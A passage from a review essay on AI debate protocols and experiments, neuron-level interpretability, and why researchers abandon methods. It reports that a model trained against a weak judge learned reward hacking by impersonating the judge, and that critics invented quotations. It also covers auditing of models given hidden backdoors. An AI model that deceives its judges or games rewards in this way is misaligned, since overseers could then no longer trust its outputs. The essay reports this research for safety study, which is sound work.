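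Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a similar example but don't assume independence. The estimator assigns probabilities to whole combinations of steps, so its probabilities can imply that exactly one of the 100 steps is wrong, with each equally likely to be the wrong one. Each step still has probability 0.99 of being correct, but the conclusion now has probability zero.

Now suppose that all 100 steps are right. A dishonest estimator can give exactly the same probabilities, and again it is wrong by only 0.01 on whichever step the prover chooses. The honest argument therefore fails in the same way as the false one. To exclude such cases, the guarantee for honest provers applies only to arguments that are stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most this probability of being wrong:

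ρ × ε

The 100-step argument has a ρ of 100, so a doubt of 0.01 about each step can remove all confidence in the conclusion. Now suppose the claim is that most published studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. The conclusion fails only if at least a quarter of the supporting studies are wrong, which gives a ρ of 4. A doubt of 0.01 about each study then lowers confidence in the conclusion by at most 0.04.

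Stability is a matter of degree, so the organisers of a debate could set ρ at 100 and accept the long chain. But the honest prover's guaranteed reward would then be tiny, and training would need roughly as many debates as there are steps to check, so debating would save nothing. The estimator's work also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, so it can handle only a few at once. Splitting the chain into halves, then quarters and so on, would keep that number small, but each split can double the effect of a doubt, and it takes seven splits to reach single steps.

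The scheme rejects some correct arguments in order to reject false ones. Even if the argument is unstable, an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, with only somewhat more computing power than the prover. The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three of its authors later found and fixed the error. In June 2026, Irving still said there was no good solution to obfuscated arguments.

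### A simpler game with a stronger guarantee

Prover-estimator debate guarantees honesty only on average over many questions, and the estimator's best strategy depends on what the prover does. In October 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues proposed rules that remove both weaknesses in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. The first debater still splits its claim into subclaims, but now says which of them are true. The second debater can then win at once by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, or choose a subclaim to dispute in the next round, with a person judging the last subclaim.

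In their example, an AI system has written a research paper, and one of its assumptions is reasonable if most of the existing literature supports it. Suppose the system says that 66 of 99 earlier papers support the assumption. If most of them don't, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false, so a critic who picks one at random has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false one. If the system says that 50 of the 99 papers support it, a single false claim would be enough to remove the majority. The critic might have to check all 50 to find it, so it can object to the argument itself instead.

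For other kinds of argument, the critic can calculate how often to pick each subclaim to have at least a 1/ρ chance of catching a lie. Over *d* rounds, the chance is at least 1/ρ*ᵈ*. With a ρ of 4 and three rounds, that is at least 1 in 64, so about 300 repeated debates would catch a false claim 99 percent of the time. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 of them.

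In this game an honest debater does best whatever its opponent does, and the guarantee holds for every question. Li and colleagues also proved that no other rules can do fundamentally better if debaters can learn about human judgement only by asking for verdicts. Debating a long chain of reasoning in which every step matters therefore still takes a lot of work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and argue only about subclaims that rest on uncertain evidence.

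These guarantees concern the verdict, but *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that debaters can reach a correct verdict while choosing which true claims to make for some other purpose.

### What the judge could not see

The theorems assume ideal players, so experiments are needed to show whether debate helps real judges. Many early experiments used comprehension questions about long texts. Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people argue for one or two turns, and their debates did not make human judges significantly more accurate. Michael and colleagues (2023) let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see, and found that debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. According to Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, debate had this advantage with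 skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4.

Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid the text from the judge, but had language models debate. The debates helped weaker models and people judge the answers, and helped more when the researchers selected the debaters' arguments for persuasiveness. In the same year, Zachary Kenton and others included tasks in mathematics, coding and logic in which the judge could see everything. On these tasks, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy, and judges did not consistently do better with debate than without help.

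The difference probably arises because a debater who can quote a hidden text also finds evidence for the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text, so part of it came from finding evidence rather than from checking arguments better. People who supervise AI systems do need help finding the decisive passage, for example in a long record of an agent's actions. But the hidden-text experiments provide little evidence about whether debate helps judges who have all the evidence and cannot follow the reasoning.

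The early comparisons also made consultancy look worse than it needs to be. Researchers often told the adviser which answer to defend, so it sometimes had to argue for a wrong answer with nobody to contradict it. A fairer comparison lets the adviser defend the answer it would give on its own.

### Do debates help people now?

The largest recent test with people is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which covers decisions by 507 people across five experiments on ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and had no hidden text. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate with three short turns on each side, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken view of the subject.

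The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate. After consultancy, in which they heard from a single adviser, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which is no real change. Debate therefore corrected some mistaken beliefs that a single adviser did not. But the debate group started lower and had more room to improve, and after the debate its judges still chose the false statement 42.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

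Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related statement that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent. They describe this as a transfer of the benefit, but chance could easily explain the difference in their sample. Groups of judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 percent under weighted voting.

Language models gained less as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though the drop was not statistically significant. When several copies of one model discussed their verdicts, a minority with the right answer gave in more often than a minority with the wrong answer. In a more varied panel, a minority with the wrong answer gave in more often.

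It is less clear whether honest debaters have a natural advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports one encouraging result. But the experiment used subjective questions with no known right answer, and a model's sincere beliefs can be wrong.

### When does a critic help a weaker AI judge?

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps if no information is hidden. A stronger model wrote a program or solved a logic puzzle, a copy of it agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In consultancy, the stronger model defended its answer without a critic. The table shows the change in the judge's score from consultancy to debate, on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

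| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | logic | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically significant, though the first fell to 7.3 with a simpler prompt. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong answers, which matters in training because a judge who accepts wrong answers teaches the model to repeat them.

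In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic had said. In the other two pairs, the critic was only about as good as the judge, and once the critic had spoken, the judge did far less checking of its own and tended to summarise the critic's opinion. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both conditions before relying on debate. Their rule is based on only five pairs of models, so it still needs to be tested on new cases.

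They also removed the rebuttals, and the judge did just as well with one answer and one critique. This helps anyone who wants a quick check, but it gives little support for the long exchanges the theory depends on. Irving said in the June interview that today's models become less accurate after a few turns of arguing back and forth. The gains so far therefore show the value of an independent critic more than that of a debate that narrows a question step by step.

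### Debate as a training method

The critic may be more useful during training, when a model has thousands of chances to learn how to fool its judge. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model to solve mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each answer was right, and its verdicts served as the reward. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure the results.

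Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, it was impersonating the judge or the critic in about 90 percent of its solutions. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to get the reward without doing the task.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which earned whatever share of the reward the solver lost. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as at the start for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic and 77.3 percent for a model trained on the true answers. Debate thus closed about 45 percent of the gap that the weak judge had caused.

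The gain was only two percentage points, but accuracy also stayed near its peak. That stability matters more, because without true answers nobody can tell when to stop training. A rebuttal from the solver also helped when the researchers weakened the judge further, though it had not helped with the stronger judge.

The benefit depended on rules that limited the critic. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think critics will hack the judge unless something restrains them. Limits of 50 to 150 words kept the critic from winning through length, but they may also prevent it from explaining a subtle error. Even with limits, critics facing the weakened judge invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem.

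Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on easier problems. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge. Kenton and colleagues say a key difference is that the model in that experiment could already solve most of its problems before training, whereas their own still had much to learn about both solving and criticising. Both studies used mathematics. A weak judge may find it harder to resist a persuasive argument about a value judgement or a research plan, the tasks where developers most need help. Debate also needed more training steps, and the models tested are now far behind the best ones.

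### The case for safety and the people who carried on

Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving sketched in 2025 how debate might support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Elasky and colleagues summarise the idea as using debate in training to produce an honest system. This works only if debate gives a reward that developers can trust, training settles on the intended behaviour, the model explores enough alternatives, and obfuscated arguments do not win. Results from Kenton and colleagues support the first assumption for mathematics, and protocols from Brown-Cohen, Li and their colleagues address the last for stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the sketch still has "a lot more holes to fill".

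Work on debate has continued since those early experiments but has moved between institutions. *Why I joined AISI* describes how Irving led one team at OpenAI and another at DeepMind before joining the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. Google DeepMind published experiments in 2024 and the training study in August 2026, and one of its researchers contributed to the new protocol in October. Developers also use methods closely related to debate. Li and colleagues mention a large training run for mathematical reasoning by Shao and colleagues (2025), in which one model criticised a proof and another criticised the criticism.

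In 2026 Irving and others from the UK institute's alignment team helped found Resolution, a nonprofit that lists debate among its research areas and aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its founders say that safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely empirical, though they have an interest in saying so because they are raising money for the alternative. They also acknowledge that, in their own approach, training may never produce the honest behaviour that the theory predicts.

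Irving believes that the plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all include some form of scalable oversight, the family of methods, including debate, in which AI systems help supervise AI systems. His view does not show how much OpenAI or Anthropic still invests in debate itself. But the visible work on debate has grown more ambitious since 2024, moving from comprehension questions to full training runs, so debate does not meet the second condition for premature abandonment.

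## Were individual neurons dropped too early as a unit of study?

Researchers had good reasons to give up on individual neurons in 2023, but most were slow to check whether those reasons still held. Since late 2025, several groups have returned to neurons with better tools and newer models and found them much easier to understand than before. Researchers can now use neurons for some of the same tasks as sparse autoencoders (SAEs), with little or no extra training. They still disagree about whether this brings anyone closer to understanding a whole model.

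### Why researchers left neurons

Neurons were the first parts of deep networks that researchers tried to interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes early studies that found units in image models that matched visual concepts a person would recognise. Other neurons seemed to have several unrelated functions. The most famous, in the image model InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer.

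Neurons in language models also looked hard to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata recalls two studies from 2023. In the first, a project he started at OpenAI, a language model wrote explanations of neurons, and about 1.7 percent of the neurons counted as interpretable on the most generous measure. In the second, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, a rater scored neurons in a small one-layer model from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

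Superposition seemed to explain these results. In superposition, a network stores concepts as combinations of neurons, as in the earlier toy example of cats, chairs and bread, so it can represent more concepts than it has neurons. This works only if few concepts are present at once. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 together mean cat, and neurons 3 and 4 together mean bread. A text about a cat eating bread activates all four neurons. If neurons 1 and 3 together stand for another concept, and neurons 2 and 4 for yet another, a text about those two concepts would activate the same four neurons.

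If networks work this way, the concepts that share a neuron are nearly arbitrary, and researchers first have to separate them with something like an SAE. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet only eight months after the study of the one-layer model, and much of the field followed.

However, polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a research note on the forum LessWrong, gives three other ways they can arise. In one, a network represents two concepts with two neurons. One concept activates both neurons equally, and the other pushes them in opposite directions. There is room for both concepts without interference, but each neuron still responds to both.

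### A second look at the image model

In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at the AI startup Goodfire, argued that superposition was the wrong explanation even for InceptionV1. He had retrained the model with architectural improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. The size and training data stayed the same, but 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

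He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks combine unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons, the small versions should have mixed them the most, but their neurons covered broader concepts instead. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one had several neurons for specific cars. The neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

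The field's main example of superposition also came from this model. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and they took this to mean that the network was storing the feature there for later layers to read. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He knows of no other published example of such a circuit.

These experiments are good evidence about InceptionV1, because only the architecture changed. They can't show what happens in a language model, which has to represent far more concepts than an image classifier.

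### What a neuron in a language model does

Each layer of a language model contains a block called an MLP, which reads the model's running list of activations *x* and adds something to it. The neurons in this debate are the units inside that block. In most recent models, each neuron computes two numbers from *x*, a gate *g* and a value *u*, and combines them into its own activation:

*a* = σ(*g*) · *u*

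The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings very negative ones close to zero. If *g* is 3 and *u* is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If *g* is −3 instead, it is about −0.3, because the gate is nearly closed. The neuron then changes the running list to:

*x* + *a* · *w*

Here *w* is a list of numbers that training has fixed for that neuron. When *a* is positive the neuron adds *w*, and when *a* is negative it subtracts *w*. Researchers call these two cases the neuron's poles and often study them separately. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, show why this makes sense. When the gate is well open, σ(*g*) is close to *g*, so:

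*a* ≈ *g* · *u* = ¼[(*g* + *u*)² − (*g* − *u*)²]

Strong positive activations therefore depend mainly on a single direction in *x*, *g* + *u*, and strong negative ones on another, *g* − *u*.

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand about 2 to 4 percent. He attributes most apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's job grows outwards from an older one during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic.

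The rise from 1.7 to 90 percent does not measure progress on a single scale, because the models, the tools and the rating standard all changed. A rater who counts related functions as one function will give higher scores.

### Looking at what neurons add

Earlier researchers mostly described a neuron by the texts that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in Anthropic's Fellows programme, also looked at what the neuron contributes to the model's output. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active in two unrelated prompts, one about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and one about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). In both cases the neuron adds the token "John". An automatic description of when the neuron activates does not mention the name.

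Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' outputs with the Jacobian lens. A lens turns activations into something a person can read, usually a list of likely tokens, as mischief (2026) explains in *the logit lens zoo*. The Jacobian lens comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) and shows which concepts a model is ready to put into words. Shone and Dunlap tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

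A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so researchers can compare neurons from different layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually meant changing many neurons, so facts were still spread out, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

The 1 percent figure measures something narrower than the older studies did. A neuron can activate for many reasons and still pass the test, as the "John" neuron does. The test therefore suits someone who wants to know how a neuron affects the answer better than someone building a detector, who needs to know which texts activate it. A lens that reads out words may also miss contributions that never become words.

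### Can a short description predict a neuron?

Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many separate blocks of neurons called experts. They first set the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations to zero, which raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9 percent. Most of a neuron's influence comes from activations in the top or bottom 3 percent of its range, so a description that fits only these activations can still cover most of what the neuron does.

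The researchers then traced which earlier parts of the network caused each strong activation and which later parts used it, and grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron's main mode was about Colorado, and a rare one was about tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Finally, AI research agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways.

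- A language model that had read the description could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would activate on a passage or whether the passage was random text.
- When the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones guessed from the description, they recovered 73 percent of the damage that it was possible to repair.
- Using the description, a model wrote texts that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

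The first test is easy because random text is rarely related to a neuron's subject. The second is much stronger evidence, since a vague or wrong description would produce the wrong activations and repair little. But it covers only strong activations, where neurons are most predictable.

### Neurons against learned dictionaries

Researchers at Transluce, an AI research lab, returned to neurons before Goodfire did. In November 2025 they showed that circuits built from neurons could be sparse and faithful. A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour, and it is faithful if it reproduces what the full model does. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as SAE features. For subject–verb agreement, their neuron circuits were about as small and faithful as those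 made from SAE features.

Shabalin and Piotrowski studied 13 published transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs that imitate what an MLP block does to its input. They found that many of the learned features were copies of single neurons. These copies made up a small fraction of most dictionaries but about half of all feature activity in the later layers. When the researchers retrained the same transcoder from a different random start, the features that recurred were mostly copies of neurons, which accounted for between 71 and 79 percent of the recurring features' activity. This may explain part of the instability between training runs that worried critics of SAEs.

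The comparison did not entirely favour neurons. Replacing a layer with only its strongest neurons worked poorly until Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a small correction. The model's predictions then stayed closer to the original than with a transcoder, although the transcoder rebuilt the layer's output more accurately. At their strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but they were harder to interpret when the researchers included weaker activations. On the 113 classification tasks where SAEs had lost to ordinary probes, neurons scored at least as high as transcoders in all eight models tested.

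Transcoders did much better than neurons at detecting particular two-word phrases. When Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 phrases, the transcoder's best feature responded to the right phrase in 75.6 percent of cases, and neurons did so in almost none. In Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1 percent. Superposition would produce this pattern, because a network with too few neurons cannot give each rare phrase its own. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect one concept per neuron when a network has enough neurons and a distributed code when it has too few. The theorem assumes that inputs contain few concepts at a time and that activations can't be negative. Gated neurons do take negative values, so it fits them only loosely. Still, the results so far make it unlikely that superposition is absent from language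 models.

### Do neurons help with safety work?

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), the same two researchers tested neurons on practical tasks in open models. They chose neurons by looking at the passages that activated each one most, its automatic description, and what it added to the output. This took no labelled examples, unlike a probe, and no training, unlike an SAE.

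These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They are therefore useful for detection mainly before anyone has collected labelled examples. When used as steering directions, they changed the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. This is a modest result, since most trained steering methods did worse than prompting in AxBench.

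The auditing results are more promising. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. Researchers had deliberately given the finetuned models hidden behaviours, such as a backdoor triggered by a particular phrase, or broad misbehaviour caused by narrow bad training. The comparison pointed to the neurons behind the new behaviour and helped an auditor find it. The method requires the original model, which a company auditing its own work will have but an outsider often won't.

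They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining the neurons helped show how. This matters to developers who rely on such training, because someone might recover the hidden knowledge.

In a smaller example, Shabalin and Piotrowski gave Gemma 3 27B impossible arithmetic puzzles and had a user keep rejecting its answers, a setup that tends to produce signs of distress. They traced backwards through the network and found neurons related to distress and apology.

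### How much of a model does this explain?

Cammarata himself warns against relying on the 90 percent figure, which he gave because early reviewers felt lost without a number. It depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what a rater regards as one thing. A neuron about the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether these count as several things or as one thing with offshoots depends on how strict the rater is.

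Scale is a more worrying problem. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 percent extra loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families tested, though only 1.4-fold in one.

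Goodfire's figure looks less impressive on a fuller count. Tigges and colleagues reported that the experts kept about 8 percent of their active neurons, but they had left alone a "shared expert" that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18 percent under Goodfire's rule. The router may also make expert neurons look tidier than they are, because it sends each expert only certain tokens. inneratom-ai found this effect in two other models but has not yet checked the one Goodfire used.

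These numbers are consistent with the claim that single neurons are readable, but the claim has limited implications because nobody can read 286,000 descriptions for each word a model produces. Particular behaviours may involve far fewer neurons, as the circuits for subject–verb agreement did. A natural next step is to look for groups of neurons that work together, as *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) does.

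Other researchers doubt that finding readable parts will lead to an understanding of complex behaviour. In October Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models. Neel Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant change to the larger picture. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch. The November papers address Potts's objection better than the other two. Cammarata agrees that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. Lindsey writes that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and a neuron's description helps explain that only if someone can connect it to many others.

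The choice of text could matter as well. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that safety researchers care most about unexpected behaviour, and asks for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. An average loss of 2.9 percent over ordinary text could hide a much larger loss on unusual text, so the weak activations that Goodfire removed might matter most there.

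Other interpretability methods besides SAEs have also seemed to find meaning in untrained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem with probes and other standard methods. Its title refers to a brain scan that seemed to show a dead fish reacting to human emotions. Tigges and colleagues guarded against part of the problem by comparing neurons with random directions, but their strongest safeguard was requiring the descriptions to predict something.

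Most of the new evidence comes from Goodfire or people connected with Anthropic. Goodfire also has money at stake, since The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks about acquiring the company or working with it. An outside check of the 90 percent estimate would help, and inneratom-ai has announced one.

### Evidence that went out of date

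The decision to move away from neurons in 2023 does not meet the third condition for premature abandonment, because the evidence bore directly on the use in question. Researchers wanted to explain neurons, and their attempts mostly failed. With the tools of the time, trying SAEs was a sensible next step. That step even helped the later revival of neurons, since Arora and colleagues traced circuits through neurons using a method that other researchers had developed for transcoders.

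But a failure to explain neurons in 2023 is evidence about both the neurons and the tools of the time, so it becomes weaker evidence about neurons as the tools improve. Superposition made this easy to overlook. Researchers might respond to a poor score on one small model by trying the next model, but another attempt looks pointless if all networks pack concepts arbitrarily. Researchers did not lack a suitable model for long, since Llama 3.1 8B, where Shone and Dunlap found the "John" neuron, has been public since July 2024.

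It is harder to say how much time the field lost. Some researchers kept working on neurons throughout, and the Jacobian lens and capable research agents are recent. The method for tracing circuits dates from 2025, and Transluce was using neurons that year. So the avoidable delay was perhaps a year, and it affected a method that has not yet been shown to be useful on the problems safety researchers most want to solve.

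## Why do researchers drop more than the evidence supports, and when are they right to move on?

Researchers who stop using a method also stop producing the results that could show they misjudged it, so an undeserved bad reputation can last a long time. They may also judge a whole method by a test of one use. But a team with little time and many options can be right to drop a method that still has some uses, because other work may be more valuable.

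### Why a bad first impression lasts

People return to restaurants they like and avoid those where they had a bad meal. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) uses this habit to explain why some mistakes correct themselves and others don't. Diners who have one excellent dinner at a mediocre restaurant come back and find out what it is usually like, while those who have one bad dinner at a good restaurant stay away and never find out.

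The hot stove effect is named after a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoids all stove lids, hot or cold. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that anyone who learns by repeating what has worked becomes biased against options that at first look worse than they are. The bias particularly affects risky and new options, and a new alignment method is usually both.

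Suppose a new method succeeds on 60 percent of tasks and the established alternative on 50 percent. Researchers try the new method on three tasks and drop it if it succeeds on fewer than half, which means on none or one. The chance of this is:

0.4³ + 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.064 + 0.288 = 0.352

They therefore lose the better method 35 percent of the time. The rate is 17 percent with 10 trials, about 10 percent with 30, and less than 2 percent with 100.

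Suppose instead that the new method is worse than the alternative and succeeds on only 40 percent of tasks. After three trials the researchers wrongly keep it 35 percent of the time, so the two mistakes are equally common at first. But researchers who keep the worse method go on using it, and the chance that it succeeds on at least half of the next 100 tasks is about 3 percent, so they will almost certainly notice their mistake. Researchers who dropped the better method see no further results from it.

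Frequent checking makes premature abandonment more likely. If the researchers reconsider after every task and drop the method as soon as its failures outnumber its successes, they will eventually abandon the better method two times out of three. Waiting for ten results before the first check lowers this to about 41 percent.

The bias can appear even when teams only cut back on testing a method instead of dropping it, a case Denrell (2024) considered in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. Suppose a method's true advantage over its baseline is 0, but single experiments vary around that with a standard deviation of 1. Each team runs two experiments, then ten more if their average is positive or one more if it is negative. Across many teams, the final average is −0.141, and 58.7 percent of teams end up with a negative average. A team that starts with an average of +1 can expect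 to finish at about 0.17 because the ten new results outweigh the first two, while a team that starts at −1 can expect to finish at about −0.67 after its one new result.

Better statistics only partly solve the problem. Denrell proved that ideal Bayesian learners, who give small samples less weight, are right on average, but most of them still end up underestimating the option, while a minority overestimate it by a larger amount.

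This milder version is closer to what alignment teams do, since Google DeepMind reduced its SAE research without ending it. Whether the bias affected anyone's view of SAEs is conjecture, because nobody has compared how many experiments teams ran after good and bad first results.

The effect also has limits. According to *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, it depends partly on whether people learn what would have happened had they chosen the option they rejected. Researchers often learn this from the papers of people who kept working on a method, so the danger is greatest when a whole field abandons it at once.

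People do not always hold on to a false first impression. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) had people draw balls from two bags with identical contents, after a start designed to make one bag look better. The false impression persisted when a draw could lose them money, but not when it could only win them some. It is unclear which of these situations a failed research project resembles.

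### When researchers learn from one another

Using a computer model, Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, found that in some conditions sharing results can spread the effects of one team's bad luck to others. Sharing should otherwise protect a field, because one team's bad luck is unlikely to happen to everyone.

In the model, a few researchers repeatedly choose between two options, such as two drugs. They know that option A works 50 percent of the time. Option B works 50.1 percent of the time, but they know only that its rate is either 50.1 or 49.9 percent. In each round, every researcher picks the option that seems better and tries it 1,000 times. They then update their beliefs using their own results and those of colleagues they are in contact with.

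A difference of 0.1 percentage points is hard to detect. A researcher who tries B 1,000 times will get fewer than 500 successes about 46 percent of the time, and will then think less of B even though it is the better option. If enough bad results come early, everyone switches to A. Nobody then collects data on B, so the group never switches back.

Zollman found that this happened more often when every researcher saw all the results than when they formed a ring and each saw only two neighbours' results. In a ring, unlucky results spread slowly, so someone may still be trying B when the results improve. Researchers in a ring also take much longer to agree. In a 2010 version of the model, researchers who started with strong opinions protected the group in a similar way, because they needed more evidence to change their minds.

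The effect depends heavily on the settings. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) reran the model with many other settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* With six researchers, the ring's advantage fell to about 2 percentage points when B worked 51 percent of the time, and it had practically vanished at 53 percent. With 100 researchers and the original tiny difference, the ring always found the right answer and the fully connected group found it 99.12 percent of the time, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group.

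Less communication therefore helps only when there are few researchers, little data per round and a small difference between the options. Rosenstock and colleagues consider it poor advice even then, since a group short of data most needs its colleagues' results. They recommend that researchers sometimes try an option they do not currently favour. Zollman also found that groups do better if their members disagree for a while before they settle, and that result did hold up across different models.

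Alignment researchers face these difficult conditions only some of the time. In AxBench, prompting beat steering so clearly that a few tests would have shown it. But only a handful of teams have compared SAEs with other ways of discovering unknown concepts, and their comparisons use different data and test SAEs against different methods. Early agreement on that question could more easily be wrong, but this is an inference from the model, and nobody has traced how opinions about SAEs spread.

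The risk grows when researchers see one another's conclusions without the data. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, explains this with a bag of red and blue marbles. Each person privately draws three marbles and then announces which colour they think is more common. Suppose the first three people say "red", and the fourth draws two blue marbles and one red. The fourth person knows that the first drew at least two reds, so their six marbles together include at least as many reds as blues. The next two announcements also lean slightly towards red. The fourth person therefore says "red" as well, and so does everyone after. The group can end up unanimous and wrong even when all the draws together favour blue. Experiments with people have largely confirmed that groups waste information in this way.

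Smith and colleagues protected their readers from this by publishing their data, their doubts and a list of other groups' results. But a researcher who hears only that a leading team has stopped working on SAEs is in the position of the fourth person. The only documented sign of this is the conversations Garriga-Alonso reported, and he didn't record whether his colleagues had read the studies.

### The bacterial theory of ulcers

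For years, stomach ulcer research was the standard example of a field that agreed too early. For much of the twentieth century, doctors treated ulcers mainly by reducing stomach acid. In the 1980s, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, is the main cause. Other researchers had proposed a bacterial cause in the nineteenth century.

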